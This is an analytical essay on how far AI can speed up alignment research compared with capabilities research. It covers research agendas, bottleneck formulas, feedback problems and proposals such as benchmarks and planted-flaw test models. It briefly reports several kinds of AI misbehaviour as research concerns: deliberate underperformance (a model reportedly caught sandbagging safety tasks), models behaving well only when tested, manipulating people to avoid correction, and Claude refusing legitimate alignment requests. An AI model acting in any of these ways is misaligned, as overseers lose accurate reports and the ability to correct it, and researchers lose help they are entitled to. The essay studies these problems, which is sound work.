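
### Alignment theory

Researchers in alignment theory try to define precisely what an aligned system would be and to prove things about it. Proving is becoming easy to automate because people can check proofs with formal methods. Most of the human effort therefore goes into formulating problems, which is also the slowest task, and the agenda has few other ways to make progress.

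Suppose theorists want to define corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Agents prove 500 theorems about a proposed definition overnight. Then someone notices that a system could satisfy the definition and still manipulate people into never wanting to correct it. The theorems are still true, but they aren't about corrigibility. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* makes the general point that nobody can write down a metric for success in advance when the research problem is itself to formalise a concept.

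Africa gives an example that is closer to current models. Researchers speak of a model's "persona", but they could define it as a state that the model tends to return to, a hidden variable, or a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different mathematics, and researchers can't tell from the mathematics which one captures what people are worried about.

If theorists spend 40% of their time on proofs and 60% on finding the right definitions, instant proofs would make them only about 1.7 times faster. They would gain somewhat more if agents could quickly show that a definition has absurd consequences, saving years of work on bad ideas. The May author gives theoretical alignment 1 out of 5 for feedback, and the January forecaster gives it a similarly low 1.38 out of 10. Nobody in this comparison expects theory to speed up early.

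People disagree about how much this matters. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post feared that if AI automates the experimental work but not the theory, companies will start AI self-improvement without a framework that holds for superintelligence, and thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this. Slow progress on theory matters little if experimental methods turn out to be enough. If they aren't, faster experiments mainly bring forward the point at which the theory is needed.

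### Threat modelling and safety cases

Threat modelling means working out the ways an AI system could cause serious harm, which a safety case then has to rule out. The January forecaster doesn't score threat modelling, and the May ranking includes threat models only as one part of technical governance. Hobbhahn expects AI to do substantial technical work on evaluations well before it can help much with threat modelling. Africa says threat modelling is hard and most people are bad at it. He singles out the AI Futures Project as an exception. When his team asked the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, about his methods, they learned that these were entirely human-driven.

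The main tasks are choosing which threats deserve attention and interpreting results. Both involve the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. Even late in automation, they imagine people acting like research funders, who read the final reports and decide where the money goes.

Agents could collect the evidence, draft the argument and look for gaps in it. But this agenda's product is a judgement about whether the evidence is enough, and it can't deliver much without that judgement, which is its slowest task.

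Delays in the overall safety assessment also affect the rest of the field. Suppose a company spends five weeks on evaluations and interpretability, done in parallel, and then eight weeks on the overall safety assessment. If agents did the first part instantly, the company would still need eight weeks instead of thirteen, so it would reach a decision only 1.6 times as fast. Automation can therefore greatly speed up an agenda without speeding up the decision that depends on its results by much.

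### The agendas compared

The differences between agendas may not last. A commenter on the May ranking guessed that AI will automate all these fields at the same time, because models already have the technical knowledge and lack only a general ability to do exploratory research. The post's author mostly agreed, but expected AI to learn implementation and reviewing first, which would favour the agendas that rely more on those tasks. Until AI can do exploratory research, formulating problems and interpreting results are the slow tasks in almost every agenda, and the agendas differ mainly in how much progress they can make without those two tasks.

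In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference from the evidence above that none of the researchers states directly.

| Agenda | Task taking most human effort now | Slowest task to automate | Can it produce value without that task? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training fixes | Formulating problems, as benchmarks† | Interpreting results, when a model could hide the failure† | Yes, for well-understood failures† | Low† |
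| Evaluations | Coding and running experiments† | Formulating problems, especially which threats to test for | Yes, when a test finds a danger; much less when a model passes† | Low for dangerous capabilities, high for alignment† |
| Interpretability | Interpreting results, including reviewing agents' work | Formulating problems, for new approaches | Partly, as useful tools† | Medium† |
| Scalable oversight | Formulating problems† | Formulating problems | Partly, by improving existing methods† | High† |
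| Alignment theory | Formulating problems† | Formulating problems | Very little† | Very high† |
| Threat modelling and safety cases | Interpreting results and choosing directions† | Interpreting results, for the overall safety assessment† | Very little† | Very high† |

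## Is alignment research held back more than capabilities research?

How dangerous a low limit on the speedup of alignment research would be depends on how much capabilities research speeds up. Suppose that, without any speedup, a company would need four years to build a model that could cause a catastrophe, and alignment researchers would need four years to learn how to align it. If AI makes both kinds of research twice as fast, both finish after two years, and the alignment research is ready in time. If AI makes alignment research five times faster but capabilities research ten times faster, the model is ready after about five months and the alignment research after about ten, which is too late even though alignment research sped up more than in the first case.

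In *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says that developers must either learn to handle more capable models safely as fast as they arrive or slow capabilities down. The hard case is when huge numbers of AI workers advance capabilities while people can't use AI for safety work. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an older Alignment Forum post, adds that nobody knows whether AI will acquire the abilities that help with alignment before the dangerous ones.

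### The January 2026 scores

The forecaster who scored five safety areas in January 2026 also scored five areas of capabilities research, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The forecaster concluded that most capabilities areas would become ten times faster before most safety areas did.

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35. The exception was pre-training, which needs so much computing power that it scored 5.37, below dangerous capability evaluations, AI control and interpretability.

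The averages below come from the published scores. The last column gives each factor's contribution to the gap of 1.24 points, after weighting.

| Factor | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Engineering | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Scheming | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Incentive | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Data | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
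| Task length | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Computing | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

The feedback and computing factors nearly cancel out, and without the feedback factor, the gap would almost disappear. The forecaster gave both factors a weight of 2.5. The averages would be equal if computing had a weight of about 5.4, which would be a big change, but the forecaster was quite unsure of the weights. The result is therefore best read as a claim that poor feedback holds back alignment research at least as much as computing power holds back capabilities research.

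Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, objected to the scheming scores in a comment. He argued that there is a good chance the AI systems won't be scheming at all, in which case alignment research might keep up, and that a single average score describes neither case well. The forecaster agreed that a better model would treat the two cases separately, but replied that dropping the scheming factor wouldn't change the conclusion. That is correct, since the gap only falls to 0.94 without it.

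### Tests that nobody can safely run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote for colleagues, gives a reason why feedback might stay worse in alignment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is much easier to get better at a task if one can try something, see the outcome and adjust.
2. The most direct test is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold for patients.
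3. Capabilities research has direct tests that are fairly safe. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, then of a whole company. The financial and legal risks grow at each step, but even at the last one an irresponsible company could probably learn from a few attempts.
4. Such tests also cover work that is hard to judge by itself. Nobody may be able to tell whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores.
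5. The direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is aligned is to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it does, nobody gets to adjust anything.
6. The safer tests may measure the wrong thing. An AI that learns to write alignment research that looks good to reviewers may learn only that.

Alignment research may therefore have no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. The author accepts that automating capabilities research could produce a misaligned AI, but argues that the feedback itself isn't what makes it dangerous. If this difference between the fields lasted while AI systems improved themselves, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment was solvable in principle.

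Much current alignment work can be tested safely and directly. A team that wants to stop a model from falsely claiming to have finished coding tasks can try its method on that model, and if the method fails, the result is a few more false claims. Direct tests become unsafe once a model could do serious harm by failing them. From then on, researchers have to rely on what they learned from weaker models.

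The author thinks the argument depends partly on how far those lessons carry over and on whether models improve smoothly or in jumps. One reader replied that progress has been rapid but continuous so far, and that more frequent releases have made the gaps between models smaller. Smaller gaps offer some reassurance if each model tends to fail in the same ways as the one before it, but less if a model at some point learns to recognise tests and behave well in them. The next model, though only slightly different, would then look safe whether or not it was.

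In a footnote, the author says that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurry, and uses it here to mean the difference between getting what one wants and getting what one can measure. Some capabilities research may also be held back because its goals are hard to measure.

### When capability gets hard to measure

Shah argues that feedback will get worse in capabilities research as models improve. Nearly all such research tries to get more capability for the same cost, so researchers have to measure capability. The obvious way is to test the model on difficult tasks. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, tasks hard enough to be informative take a long time to run. A team can change its training method and test it again hundreds of times a month if each round of testing takes an hour, but at most 15 times if each round takes two days.

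Developers could put a lot of work into making these tests faster, or look for a quick substitute that predicts the results. Shah accepts that some areas don't have this problem. Researchers who make a model cheaper to run keep its capability fixed, so they don't need to measure it. Pre-training researchers already have a good substitute, which is how well the model predicts text.

Alignment researchers have never been able to use the obvious test, which is to let an AI run until it has enough power to take over and see whether it does. They have had to use substitutes, many of which are quick. Shah therefore expects that much alignment research could still proceed with tasks that take minutes or hours when capabilities researchers need much longer ones.

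Shah and the UK note agree that nobody can run the real test of alignment, but they draw almost opposite conclusions. Shah focuses on how soon researchers get an answer, while the note focuses on whether the answer is right. Quick substitutes for the real test let agents do a great deal of alignment research, but they don't help much if a misaligned model can pass them. Shah's argument seems stronger for training fixes and other work on known failures, where the substitutes are fairly good, and the note's argument seems stronger for an overall safety assessment.

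Shah's point also isn't enough to reverse the January result. It applies to three of the five capabilities areas (post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding). Even if the feedback scores for all three fell to 1, the lowest possible score, capabilities research would still be ahead by 0.2 points.

### Dependence on computing power

The best reason to doubt that alignment research is held back more is that capabilities research needs so much computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Extra AI labour can't speed up research much if experiments have to wait for chips.

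Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so four times the labour makes AI research only a little more than twice as fast. Suppose alignment research needs less computing and therefore has a higher exponent, say 0.8 (an invented number). Four times the labour would then make it 3.0 times as fast. But AI would probably not increase useful labour equally in both fields. If it multiplied labour by 7.5 in capabilities research and only by four in alignment research, the two would speed up equally. If it multiplied capabilities labour by more than 7.5, capabilities research would speed up more.

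Cunningham and colleagues show that capabilities research also has Amdahl-style limits. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI finds better algorithms for only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall, unless AI also started to help with the other step. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

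For the same reason, they think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on easily verified tasks than on all tasks at once. This would probably be worse for alignment. Agents would get better at running both alignment and capabilities experiments, but not much better at judging what the results mean. Capabilities researchers could often follow the benchmark scores, while alignment researchers would have many more results to interpret.

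### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

If AI progress kept accelerating even with no growth in human researchers or computing power, any fixed ceiling on alignment research would eventually be too low. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress a self-sustaining acceleration, and they calculate how strong the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be to cause this.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their estimates, raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, which take roughly 15% more research effort to develop. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers faster.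 If Anthropic's staff were right in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

So the loop was not yet strong enough, even on an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI about doubled the value of their work in March 2026, which would mean a gain of only about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising. By autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated a twelvefold gain. Spread over 16 points, that would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. However, that model probably scores more than 16 points higher, which would make the return per point lower, and the measured pace of progress had not quite doubled.

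*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether recent rates of progress would eventually produce a self-sustaining acceleration if they continued. In Tadepalli's model, this requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which sets the human-bottleneck ceiling. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI gets done with a given amount of computing power. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more kinds of task.

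For efficiency, the test compares two yearly growth rates:

$$\text{efficiency return} = \frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

A return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the work the same chips can do, which is enough to keep progress accelerating. To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli compares the growth of the human-bottleneck ceiling with the growth of research effort. He estimates the ceiling's growth from METR's task lengths and finds that each time the length of the tasks AI can do doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do half the work at first, two doublings would leave them with 8% of it. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45.

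Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability high enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency high enough | 7% |
| Neither high enough | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, which makes it the more likely limit. A shortage of computing power for experiments, which his model leaves out, could stop the acceleration even when both returns are high enough to sustain it.

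If efficiency is the limit, it holds back both kinds of research, since cheaper AI labour would help alignment teams too. The high return on capability is harder to apply to alignment. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than a certain length, but AI could be bad at some short alignment tasks, such as judging whether a benchmark really measures deception, which might take an expert only an hour. If 30% of alignment work stayed like this, the ceiling on the speedup of alignment research would stop rising at 3.3 if no kind of work could replace another, or at about 22 with the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, while the ceiling for capabilities research kept rising.

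### Evidence that would decide it

Nobody has measured the speedups of alignment and capabilities research in the same way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The best measurement so far, from METR's study of Anthropic, covers only capabilities. Alignment research has no such figure, partly because there is no agreed score for tracking its progress.

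Companies could still compare the inputs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A similar list for alignment research, with the hours each task takes, would show how much work remains slow in each field. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how researchers divide their time.

A survey would be a cheap way to study the disagreement about computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If alignment managers mostly wanted researchers and capabilities managers mostly wanted computing power, AI labour would help alignment more than the January scores suggest. Managers can be wrong about this, so a better but much more expensive test would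 be to randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power teams get.

Feedback matters most and is the hardest to study. Researchers could record which training fixes and honesty tests worked on one generation of models, then check whether they still work on the next. If most kept working as models became much more capable, quick substitutes would look trustworthy and Shah's view would gain a lot of support. If they often failed unexpectedly, alignment research would be in a much worse position than capabilities research, even if its experiments ran just as fast. Success on every generation so far would still leave some doubt about whether they would work on the first model too dangerous to test directly.

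## What could raise the ceiling?

Making alignment experiments even faster would do little to help alignment research keep up, because the ceiling depends only on the tasks that stay slow. If the other tasks take no time, the formula becomes

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{\sum_{\text{slow tasks}} \frac{p}{s}}$$

where p is again a task's share of the original time and s is its speedup. In the five-task example, formulating problems, choosing directions and interpreting results still take 31.7 of the original 100 days, so the ceiling is 3.2. A proposal can raise it by reducing a slow task's share, usually by turning some of the work into something agents do quickly, or by speeding the task up.

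### Turning judgement into measurement

Agents make fast progress on problems that have a score, so an obvious remedy is to create scores for more problems. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers ways to turn alignment's conceptual challenges into measurable tasks.

The broadest proposal is AISafetyResearchBench, a large benchmark for AI systems that do safety research. Nobody has built it yet. In a November LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that the field should build it because existing benchmarks each cover only one aspect of safety research. Suitable tasks include auditing games, defending models against jailbreaks, and training small models to behave better. Researchers would learn from the scores which tasks they can hand to which model, and AI companies would have a ranking to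 compete on.

Tests of safety research ability might also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A low score could just mean that a model is bad at the work, but it would be suspicious if the same model did well on similar capabilities tasks.

frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising. Some questions are also hard to score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. And most of the suggested tasks are ones that AI already speeds up a lot. Getting better at them would free people for other work, but it would raise the ceiling only if a score replaced some of the slow work.

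Researchers have managed this for a small part of interpretability. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave agents 20 concepts, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the feature inside one of Google's Gemma models that best represents each concept. There are 131,072 features to choose from. The agent writes test sentences, sees which features respond, and submits one. A program then checks three things: how strongly the feature responds compared with all the others, whether it stays quiet on confusable text (such as English text about Portuguese), and whether turning it up makes the model produce the concept. The score for the last check is

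$$\text{steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}} - \max(T_{\text{none}},\ T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

Each T is a rating from 0 to 4 of how much the model's output expresses the concept. The three ratings are for output with the feature turned up, with no change, and with a random change of the same size. If the ratings are 3, 1 and 1.5, the score is 37.5. Subtracting the larger of the two control ratings keeps an agent from getting credit for something the model would have written anyway.

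The best agents' features came close to the experts' at not activating on confusable text, scoring 92.9 points against 98.9. On steering, the best agent scored only 31.5 against 57.8. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements, but the score exposes these errors, which makes them easier to fix. However, people had already picked the concepts and experts had already found good features for them, while nobody has a reference answer for a feature that represents a plan to deceive.

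### Test models with hidden flaws

Researchers can create a reference answer by planting a flaw in a model themselves. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes that all auditing researchers measure progress by how often an AI agent finds the flaws hidden in a standard set of test models. Their job would then be to build tools that raise this number. Marks thinks alignment lacks such measures, which makes it hard to bring in new people and to tell which lines of research are making progress.

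Building the test models is slow but getting faster. Marks estimates that an early one took 8 to 12 months of staff time, and guesses that he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. About 30% of the original time probably went into developing a training technique that can now be reused.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He thinks great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones, and that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad, and that a good way to prove an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can. Ngo's objection seems weaker for auditing than for alignment theory, because whether an agent found the hidden flaw is a matter of fact.

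Greenblatt's more specific worry about the same proposal is that the test models will be quite unlike the misaligned models that concern him most, in which case better scores wouldn't help much. Results from *AuditBench* give this some support. With ordinary chat tools, its agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger kind of training against confessing. A team that tested its tool only on the first group would greatly overestimate how well it works, and nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

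Chen and colleagues note that people have to adapt benchmarks to each generation of models as the tasks become too easy, so some of the slow work has to be repeated each time.

### Building an instrument for the slow step

A LessWrong comment suggests finding the step that holds a science back, studying it until it is well understood, and only then automating it. The comment's example is the thermometer. A machine that imitated a person touching an object and reporting "quite hot" would automate the observation. A thermometer is far more useful because somebody first noticed that a single number predicts a great deal, including which of two objects will warm up when they touch.

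An alignment instrument of this kind would measure something that reliably predicts how a model behaves when nobody is checking. It would replace much of the interpretation with measurement, reducing the share of the slowest work. The commenter criticises people who start from a new AI technique and look for a research task to apply it to. Someone who wants to automate research summaries, for example, should first study excellent ones and work out what makes them useful.

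The proposal's weakness is that understanding the slow step is itself slow conceptual work. The commenter admits that people have tried to explain how science works for a couple of centuries, mostly without much success. So for alignment, the proposal describes what a solution would look like more than how to get one.

### Making AI better at conceptual work

Cotton-Barratt would rather speed up the slow work directly. He doesn't think empirical research is a priority for people trying to accelerate automation, because companies are building the necessary abilities anyway. He thinks conceptual research could lag, since it has no clear signal of progress. He also thinks that automating conceptual research well would nearly solve the whole problem, because the AI could then prepare the other types of alignment work for automation and judge how far to trust the methods.

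This is partly a disagreement with frmsaul, who wants benchmarks so that AI improves at safety research as quickly as at capabilities research. If skill at capabilities experiments carries over to alignment experiments, a benchmark for alignment experiments would do little to speed up that improvement, although it could still catch sandbagging.

Cotton-Barratt suggests several methods:

- choosing good training data
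- building software around a model that draws more research out of it
- extracting more signal from existing conceptual research
- creating benchmarks for conceptual ability, or at least finding good ideas for them.

The forecaster who scored research areas in January 2026 adds that safety researchers could provide more data by publishing their internal notes, failed experiments and recorded brainstorming sessions.

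Cotton-Barratt warns that accelerating this kind of automation is "somewhat fraught", because it could feed into dangerous technologies. An AI that is better at working out what to measure would help capabilities researchers too. He still thinks it is probably worth doing.

Some of the benchmarks he asks for already exist. According to Epoch AI, LMCA, a dataset from Redwood Research, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in areas such as philosophy and AI safety. A model rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and those of experts. This works even when experts disagree about the position, as long as they can agree that a particular argument against it is weak. Anthropic describes another dataset, ACCoRD, which tests consistency and so needs no expert answer. If a model calls an argument strong and a paraphrase of it weak, at least one of those ratings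 is wrong, but a model can also be consistent and still be wrong.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning brings out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and suggests that future work could use it to build reward models, which score another model's output during training. Such reward models would supply the missing signal, but they would also teach the model being trained any mistakes that the experts share. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could go unnoticed in this way.

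### How well experts agree

A benchmark built from expert judgement can be only as good as that judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested expert judgement of research directions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged 135 proposals for safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers.

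Researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards, so talking did not help overall. Agreement reached 68% only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only these strongly confident judgements, including comparisons between proposals on different questions, and only where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

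The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, and almost all the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Part of the problem seems fixable. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, models scored 17 points higher when they weren't shown the question.

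A model could reach human level on TASTE fairly soon. It would match experts on the minority of choices where they agree, which would help discard clearly bad proposals. The remaining choices have no agreed answer to train on, and even where experts agree, they could be wrong. A better test would be to carry out some of the rejected proposals and see how they turn out, but this is slow and expensive.

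### Adding experienced researchers

If human judgement is the scarce input, funders could pay for more of it. Africa advises the field to stop funding people mainly to implement experiments, and to invest heavily in experienced researchers with good judgement and in tools that let them direct a lot of AI work. When experiments are easy to run, he argues, choosing a good direction matters more because one person's choice guides far more work. He thinks grants and academic funding should go to open-ended technical work and formalization. His own team would concentrate on formalization and strategic judgement. He also expects the right mathematicians to become a much better investment.

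He has low confidence in his view that the field should hire many such people. One reason for caution is that the TASTE results suggest funders would struggle to tell who has good judgement, since researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. Many researchers also learn judgement by implementing other people's experiments for a few years. If nobody pays for that work, the field may have fewer experienced people later.

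More people can also run more projects at once, but they don't speed up thinking that has to happen in sequence.

### Writing research plans in advance

The January forecaster suggests that people write detailed research proposals now for AI systems to carry out later, which would require less new insight from the AI. The slow work in the formula still has to be done, but people do it earlier, when there is less hurry. If a team has already formulated the problem and chosen the direction before the critical period begins, only 13 of the 34.7 days in the five-task example remain. Work that used to take 100 days would then go 7.7 times faster during that period.

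However, plans go out of date. A plan for detecting deception in 2026 models may address the wrong question for 2028 models, and the first results often change what a team wants to know. If half of the planning had to be redone, the speedup would fall to 4.2. Advance plans therefore suit work that will probably be needed whatever future models are like, such as checking whether an honesty test still works on each new model.

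### Changing institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers, rather than AI capability, are the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

Africa's notes give examples of barriers that a smarter model would not automatically remove. Anthropic concluded that its AI systems lacked context and tools, and responded with shared documents and better software. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude refused too many legitimate requests for help with alignment research. Africa also mentions that posts for theoretical research are hard to fill. Another barrier is the idle time Anthropic measured, when Claude sessions were waiting for people.

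Whether such barriers are the main limit depends on how much time they take. Suppose the 100-day project also included ten days of waiting for approvals and access, which AI did not shorten. If AI did all five tasks instantly, the waiting would limit the speedup to a factor of 11. But at the assumed speedups, the three slow tasks still take 31.7 days, about three times as long as the waiting. Institutional delays would become the main limit only if they were much longer than ten days, or once AI became good at the slow tasks.

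The evidence on capabilities research also counts against a strong version of the claim. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic, where alignment researchers deal with many of the same approvals and tools. If institutions hold alignment research back more than capabilities research, the cause must be specific to alignment, such as smaller budgets or a lack of authority to delay a release.

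The paper is more convincing as a warning that capability will not be *sufficient*. A better model doesn't give a safety team more staff or make its company wait for the team's results. Researchers could test how much institutions matter by giving the same new model to several alignment teams that organise their work differently. If some sped up far more than others, organisation would explain much of the difference.

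### Early access and computing power

The January forecaster also proposes that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The head start itself may add little. If the new model is better only at experiments and literature, it can raise the speedup in the example from 2.9 to at most 3.2, so the month adds about eight days of work at the pace without AI. If it also makes the slow tasks 1.5 times as fast as they are with current AI, the month adds more than a month of work at that pace.

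The delay to capabilities research could matter more. If the new model would have raised that research from five times its old pace to six, the company gives up a month of progress at the old pace. This gives it a reason to shorten the month when a competitor is close behind. Safety researchers would also be relying on the model before anyone had studied it much, and early access would help them little if the model were sandbagging.

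The forecaster also proposes that companies commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research. This would mostly speed up experiments. In the earlier variation where waiting for training runs limited the project's speedup to about 2.5, halving the wait would raise the speedup to about 2.7. More computing power helps most in work such as searching for training fixes, where experiments take up most of the time. The commitment would also have to last. OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, but that team no longer exists.

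### Which part of the formula each proposal changes

The table applies the proposals to the five-task example. The sizes of the effects are invented, so it can't show which proposal is best.

| Proposal | What it changes | Assumed effect | Speedup | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Benchmarks, test models and instruments | Share of a slow task | Half of interpreting becomes as fast as experiments | 3.3 | 3.8 |
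| Better conceptual AI | Speed of the slow tasks | They go 1.5 times as fast as with current AI | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| More experienced researchers | Speed of the slow tasks | They take a quarter less time | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Plans written in advance | Share of slow tasks left for the critical period | Half of formulating and choosing is already done | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| More computing power, or early access to a better coding model | Speed of the fast tasks | Experiments and literature go twice as fast again | 3.0 | 3.2 |

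The row for benchmarks leaves out the work of building them. If building one added 3.3 days of formulating, the speedup would fall from 3.3 to 3.0, erasing almost all of the gain. If five projects shared the benchmark, the speedup would be 3.2. A benchmark is therefore worth building mainly when many projects can use it.

Combining the proposals helps more than any one of them alone. With benchmarks, better conceptual AI and advance plans together, the example project goes 7.1 times faster, and the ceiling rises to 9.5. Some of the benefits overlap, though, because the better AI becomes at formulating problems, the less time a team saves by formulating them in advance.
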